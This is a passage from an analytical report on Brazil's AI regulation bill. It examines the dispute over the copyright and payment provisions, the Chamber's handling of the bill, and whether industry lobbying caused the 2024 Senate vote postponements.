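The note compares Brazil with Japan and Singapore, which it describes as broadly permitting AI training, and with the EU, where rights holders can opt out by technical means. This supports the claim that Brazil's rules would be unusually strict. But the note offers no cost estimate, survey of developers or investment study, and whether payment would stop development depends on the price, which Article 65 leaves to negotiation. The objection to disclosure is even weaker, at least against the text as passed, because a summary that protects trade secrets reveals much less than a full dataset.

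Branco later argued that large technology companies can afford licences and keep competing, but that startups and non-profit organisations may not be able to. Article 65 takes a developer's size into account when setting the payment, which should help small firms, but it doesn't exempt them.

The creators' April letter and September article came out before the note, so they don't address its forecasts. Rosa had already described the leading AI companies as well-funded global giants, which is a fair reason to charge those companies but not a small Brazilian firm. On 5 December Senator Humberto Costa compared information and creative work to the iron a metal industry needs, and objected to letting anyone use them without paying.

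Data Privacy Brasil also opposed the deletion. Its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), issued the same day as the associations' note, supported Gomes's latest text and listed the attack on the copyright section among industry's efforts to dilute the bill. The organization said Articles 62 to 65 guaranteed creators' personality rights, though those articles deal mainly with disclosure, permission and payment.

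### The culture ministry's position

The culture ministry's copyright secretary, Marcos Alves de Souza, countered industry's argument about legal obstacles by telling deputies in September 2025 that training AI on a work without permission already violates the Copyright Law in at least six ways. On this view, deleting the section would leave AI companies facing expensive and unpredictable lawsuits.

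The argument depends on the ministry's reading of the law. In August 2026, Souza supported it by citing the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ended in a settlement. He treated the settlement as a kind of confession, but it is weak evidence because companies also settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

The ministry made a stronger case that payment is practical. It expected collecting societies to handle most licences, as they do for music streaming, and companies with large catalogues to negotiate directly. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais also listed companies developing ways to trace works through AI output. But a workable payment system may still favour large publishers and record companies over individual authors.

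### Why the copyright section survived

The senators' explanations partly explain why copyright and the recommendation-systems clause were treated differently. Gomes said he removed the clause because it was too generic and could affect freedom of expression. On copyright, he said he tried to balance the sectors' interests without unduly restricting authors' rights.

Marcos Rogério, whose amendment helped remove the platform clause, did not object to the substance of the copyright rules. He wanted to put them in the Copyright Law because he feared that two special laws on the same subject would conflict. He offered to support an urgent separate bill and did not press his amendment in committee. He also said that affected groups had appealed to both him and Gomes, and that some of those who approached him were friends.

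According to Senado Federal's transcript, Gomes accepted one of the late copyright amendments, number 191, and parts of seven others. He did not explain which wording he took from the seven. He rejected four, including Mecias de Jesus's Amendment 161. Its text, also published by Senado Federal, would have allowed developers to mine lawfully accessed works under certain conditions, without limiting this to research institutions. *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), a Núcleo report republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, states that Pacheco rejected all the amendments, which doesn't match the committee's decisions.

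The rest of this explanation is inference. Opponents could attack the platform clause as censorship, but a duty to pay musicians was much harder to attack that way. The artists also had supporters on both sides of the Senate. Costa and Rodrigues belonged to the governing Workers' Party, and Gomes and Marcos Rogério to the opposition Liberal Party. When a colleague mentioned a musician who had phoned to congratulate Gomes, Gomes added that the *sertanejo* (Brazilian country) musicians and the songwriters supported him too. He also thanked the broadcasting industry, so the creators had corporate allies.

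Technology companies may have cared more about the platform clause, which Congresso em Foco described as their main concern. They may have conceded on copyright once they had won on platforms, but nobody at the 5 December meeting described such a deal.

### The dispute in the Chamber

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee in April 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee held 12 hearings between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Both sides sought changes to the Senate's compromise. One presentation to deputies proposed extending the Article 63 exemption to companies and limiting disclosure to the name of the database, while another asked for Article 63 to be deleted.

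In September 2025 the culture ministry also proposed requiring payment only for training generative AI and giving companies tax credits for the content they buy, both of which would help developers. Other proposals would prevent creators from waiving or transferring their right to payment and require a licence for commercial use of AI output.

By August 2026 the government had a fuller proposal, which would require payment for any system on the Brazilian market, even if it was trained entirely abroad. A year earlier, the ministry had told deputies that foreign companies would have to respect Brazilian law regardless, so the new clause suggests that the Senate wording was less secure than the ministry had claimed. Individuals and small businesses would have to use collective licensing. Platforms would have to provide a technical way to opt out and could not punish anyone who used it. Souza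 said that some European publishers who opted out of AI use had disappeared from search rankings.

Schirru proposed a federal levy on large generative AI companies to fund public AI infrastructure, culture and direct payments to creative workers. He meant it to supplement copyright licences, partly because licences miss independent authors and collaborative projects such as Wikipedia. Marina Pita of the presidential communications office replied that a levy could not replace a private right, since rights holders could still sue. She preferred collective licensing, with every work included by default and a single place for companies to pay.

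In July 2026 Gandelman, who chairs the IAB's copyright committee, warned that the Chamber was discussing whether to remove all or part of the section. She did not name any deputies or cite a draft, and the IAB is not a neutral source, since its president had signed the creators' letter.

In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote. Ribeiro was still writing his report, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Ribeiro's report had still not appeared when the advisory council met on 3 August. On 25 September Souza and Margareth Menezes, who became culture minister in 2023, renewed the case for payment in *Direito autoral é insumo para a IA generativa e deve ser remunerado* (Menezes and Souza, 2026), calling copyright an input to generative AI that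 developers must pay for.

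## Why the 2024 votes were postponed, and the accusations of industry pressure

The Senate committee meant to vote on the bill before the July 2024 recess but did not approve it until 5 December. Critics blamed lobbying for the delay. Senators who shared industry's objections asked for more time, and Gomes accepted many of their amendments in the meantime. But the recess, the October municipal elections and a dispute over censorship also slowed the bill.

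### The accusation

The most direct accusation came from Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, members of Diracom, an organisation concerned with the right to communication. In an opinion article for the news site Brasil de Fato in late November 2024, they wrote that the committee had tried and failed to vote because of lobbying by technology companies and CNI, and resistance from the right and far right.

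They also accused the government of changing sides. They said it had quietly supported the bill but began pushing for a weaker text after economic ministries and the industry ministry joined the negotiations. They suggested that business had "possibly" set those ministries' agenda.

The article describes the companies' demands in detail but cites no document or witness to show that lobbying stopped the July vote. A news report on the same site, Brasil de Fato, published shortly before the 3 December meeting, named CNI, Google and Meta as resisting the bill but attributed the July postponement to a decision by Viana. Neither piece includes a reply from CNI or the companies.

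Data Privacy Brasil was mainly worried about the bill being weakened. It called the moves by powerful industries extremely worrying but supported Gomes's text, despite what it saw as setbacks for workers.

The accusation may be only partly true. Industry may have wanted a delay without causing it, or won changes to the bill during a delay that had other causes.

### How the votes slipped

| Date in 2024 | What happened | Main changes in the next text |
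|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Gomes read his report and the committee approved more hearings | Protection for trade secrets, a narrower platform clause |
| 4 July | Gomes read a revised text and Viana set a vote for 9 July | None before 9 July |
| 9 July | Viana called off the vote | Voluntary preliminary assessment, exemption for pre-market research, fewer worker protections |
| 28 November | Gomes read a new text and Viana set a vote for 3 December | Platform clause removed by 5 December |
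| 3 December | Viana delayed the vote by 48 hours | Same version as above |
| 5 December | The committee approved the bill but the plenary put off its vote | Gomes recommended none of the plenary amendments |
| 10 December | The Senate passed the bill | |

By 18 June, Viana had been trying for three weeks to get the report read, according to Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião* (2024). He wanted a vote before the recess and warned senators not to use requests and amendments to delay the bill until the second half of the year. Marcos Rogério had filed several requests affecting the timetable. Senator Laércio Oliveira, who had filed almost 30 amendments, wanted the hearings held before the report was read.

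Pontes had a better argument for waiting. He said the 2023 hearings had dealt with the jurists' draft and Gomes's text was substantially different, so even people who had taken part needed another chance to comment. Contarato replied that the committee had already held ten hearings with more than 80 guests and extended its deadline twice. Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, was willing to allow more time for study but wanted a vote before the recess.

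As a compromise, Gomes read the report that day and the committee approved more hearings. Gomes was still annoyed. He said that last-minute negotiations had left him reading out passages he disagreed with, and he found it strange that groups that had attended the hearings were now pressing for extensions. He asked companies and associations to make their demands under their own names, and told anyone who wanted no regulation to admit it.

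On 4 July Gomes read the revised text. Viana said that Pacheco wanted a plenary vote in the week of 15 July, according to Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião* (2024). Pontes asked for more time to let ideas settle. Gomes was willing to keep negotiating if everyone respected the points already agreed, but said that doing otherwise would be stalling or a boycott.

At the start of the 9 July meeting, Marcos Rogério objected that only six members, too few for a valid decision, had been present when Viana gave senators time to study the revised report (Senado Federal, *21ª Reunião*, 2024). Viana rejected this because he had granted the study period in June. He then announced his own decision not to hold a vote that day, so the procedural objection can't explain the postponement.

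Viana said the votes were postponed mainly because senators needed to be clear about what they were voting on, and because a very controversial text would not advance in the plenary or the Chamber. He blamed much of the controversy on people who made money on social media by claiming that the bill would bring censorship.

Senator Izalci Lucas, who had a CNI report with him, said the bill would hold back innovation and that Brasscom and other associations had the same concerns. He asked the committee to wait until after the recess. Viana replied that the committee had accepted nine of CNI's ten points, but the tenth had become a controversy. Gomes gave the same figures and complained of a statement that criticised all of the committee's work over the one remaining point, which neither of them identified.

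Gomes also saw little to gain from a quick vote, because the bill would have sat untouched through the recess and then joined about ten other Senate bills stalled in the Chamber.

The committee had been due to close in August, but the Senate kept extending it, including in September. Viana was away for almost five months. Gomes had mentioned in July that Viana was a prospective candidate for mayor of Belo Horizonte, and municipal elections were held in October. The committee still held a hearing on 4 September, while he was away.

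When Gomes presented the next text on 28 November, he said that all sectors of society had pleaded for more time. He added that the affected industries had been slow to pay attention to the bill, according to Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião* (2024). Marcos Rogério had two more requests pending, one to postpone the debate and one to postpone the vote. Viana declared both moot and set the vote for 3 December.

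On that day Gomes's revised report was added to the agenda at 12:40, seven minutes before the meeting time listed in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). Opposition and government senators both questioned parts of the wording, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*. Viana gave them 48 hours to discuss it with Gomes and promised a vote whether or not they agreed. The late arrival of the new version largely explains the two-day delay.

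The committee approved the bill on the morning of 5 December, without a roll-call vote. Randolfe Rodrigues hoped the plenary would vote the same day, but senators asked for more time to study the text, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024). They approved only an urgency request, which sped up the bill's passage. Pacheco rejected late attempts to postpone the vote again, and the Senate passed the bill on 10 December.

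### Did industry want a delay?

Parts of industry probably wanted the votes postponed, judging by what sympathetic senators said. On 18 June Pontes told the committee that if he asked the private-sector representatives in the room who wanted another hearing, many would raise their hands. Izalci used CNI's report to support his request on 9 July. But nobody at that meeting quoted CNI as asking for a postponement, and it may have wanted changes to the bill without wanting to delay it.

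Other businesses may have wanted a law sooner. Gomes said on 4 July that the lack of progress was hurting the health and financial sectors, which were already using AI without clear rules. Groups outside business also asked for more time. ITS, for example, had found the consultation on the April draft too short.

According to Gomes, CNI broadly agreed with the text by December, which gave it less reason to want a delay. Izalci thanked Gomes for accepting ten of his amendments (Senado Federal, *24ª Reunião*, 2024).

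### Did lobbying cause the delay?

The evidence that industry pressure delayed a vote is strongest for 9 July. Viana and Gomes both complained that the confederation was still attacking the bill after winning nearly everything it had asked for, and their complaints were part of the controversy that led Viana to cancel the vote. Congresso em Foco also blamed the mid-year delays on a deadlock involving business and the large technology companies over the report, but it cited no source.

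But Viana spent more of the meeting on claims of censorship than on CNI. Marcos Rogério said that only a small part of the text was really about AI and that it strayed into social networks and disinformation. Viana had insisted in June that the report stayed well away from fake news. That was not quite right, because the June text included the recommendation-systems clause, and the report Gomes read aloud warned that such systems could skew political debate. Some of the online claims may have been false, but the text did contain a provision that opponents could object to.

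This opposition is hard to separate from lobbying because the platforms wanted the same provision removed. Valente and Martins wrote that digital platforms and supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro had both targeted the rules for social networks. Senators worried about free speech didn't need companies to persuade them, though companies could have supplied them with arguments.

The number of amendments may also explain the postponements. There were 56 by 18 June, 129 by 4 July and 198 by the committee vote. Each new text prompted more amendments, which Gomes then had to analyse before revising the text again.

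Lobbying can also produce amendments. Oliveira told the committee on 18 June that someone who knows the subject better than a senator may bring him an idea, which the senator then turns into an amendment. Many people had visited Oliveira to discuss AI in the previous ten days. Marcos Rogério also said various sectors had brought demands to his office.

Núcleo went further, citing anonymous Senate sources who said companies had drafted amendments. Oliveira's account makes this more believable, but he named no visitors and described receiving ideas, not finished wording. The Senate has refused to release visitor lists, which could show who entered the building shortly before an amendment appeared, but not who wrote it.

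Lobbying is a weaker explanation for the later delays. On 3 December both government and opposition senators had objections, and on 5 December the plenary had received the text only hours earlier. Lobbying's role in the gap between July and November is less clear. The recess and elections account for much of the gap, but the elections were over by the end of October and Gomes still needed another month. Negotiations over the text probably explain some of that extra month, and business was one of several parties to them.

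### Did the delay weaken the bill?

The delay helped industry, whoever caused it. Gomes rejected amendments 67, 74, 80 and 104 on 4 July but accepted all four on 28 November. The amendments came from Pontes, Marcos Rogério, Oliveira and Izalci, the same senators who had pressed for more time in June and July. Three removed the concept of a designated person in charge, which Gomes thought would make companies' internal governance too rigid. The fourth stopped regulators from using a system's large scale as a criterion for classifying it as high-risk.

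Gomes also changed his mind about algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organisation studies how a system could affect people's rights. In July he rejected amendments 63, 65, 66, 87 and 120, arguing that risk-based regulation needed some public scrutiny. In December he partly accepted all five in order to remove "excessive" requirements. If the committee had voted on 9 July, its text would have kept the stricter requirements.

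Valente and Martins reported that the November text had also dropped most of the section on work, including measures against mass dismissals and the right to human review of automated decisions affecting workers. Humberto Costa was still asking for human review on 5 December, citing app workers removed from a platform without knowing why.

André Fernandes, a director of the research institute IP.Rec and a member of CDR, told Brasil de Fato that many requirements had become voluntary "good practices" and that much was no longer classified as high-risk. He considered the remaining controls only partly sufficient.

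Credit scoring came off the high-risk list before Viana called off any vote, so not every concession came from a postponement. On 18 June Gomes told the committee that credit scoring should stay on the list because of its serious consequences for people. On 4 July he treated its removal as already agreed and corrected the text to match, citing an amendment by Viana.

It is harder to tell when the platform clause was removed. Large technology companies had lobbied intensely against it, according to Congresso em Foco, and it was gone by the committee vote on 5 December. But Gomes submitted his latest revision on 3 December, so he may have dropped the clause before the 48-hour delay began.

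Business also lost some arguments. Valente and Martins had feared that the November text would close the high-risk list, but acknowledged that it didn't. In December Gomes rejected proposals to give business confederations seats in the oversight system and to create duty-free zones for AI data centres. The copyright rules survived. Some of the changes, such as making preliminary assessments voluntary, were reasonable. Industry gained from the delay, but that doesn't prove it sought the delay for that reason.

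### Delay in the Chamber

The bill moved even more slowly in the Chamber, where the platforms also came under suspicion. Motta's reasons for ruling out a vote in June 2026 were an unfinished report and the lack of an agreement with the Senate, neither of which involved industry. Gomes had warned in July 2024 that Senate bills did not advance without an agreement between the two houses.

In November 2026, while the bill was still awaiting a vote, news reports described a bloc of deputies aligned with the platforms. Such a bloc could delay or change a bill, but the deputies' agreement with the companies is not evidence that they acted at the companies' request.
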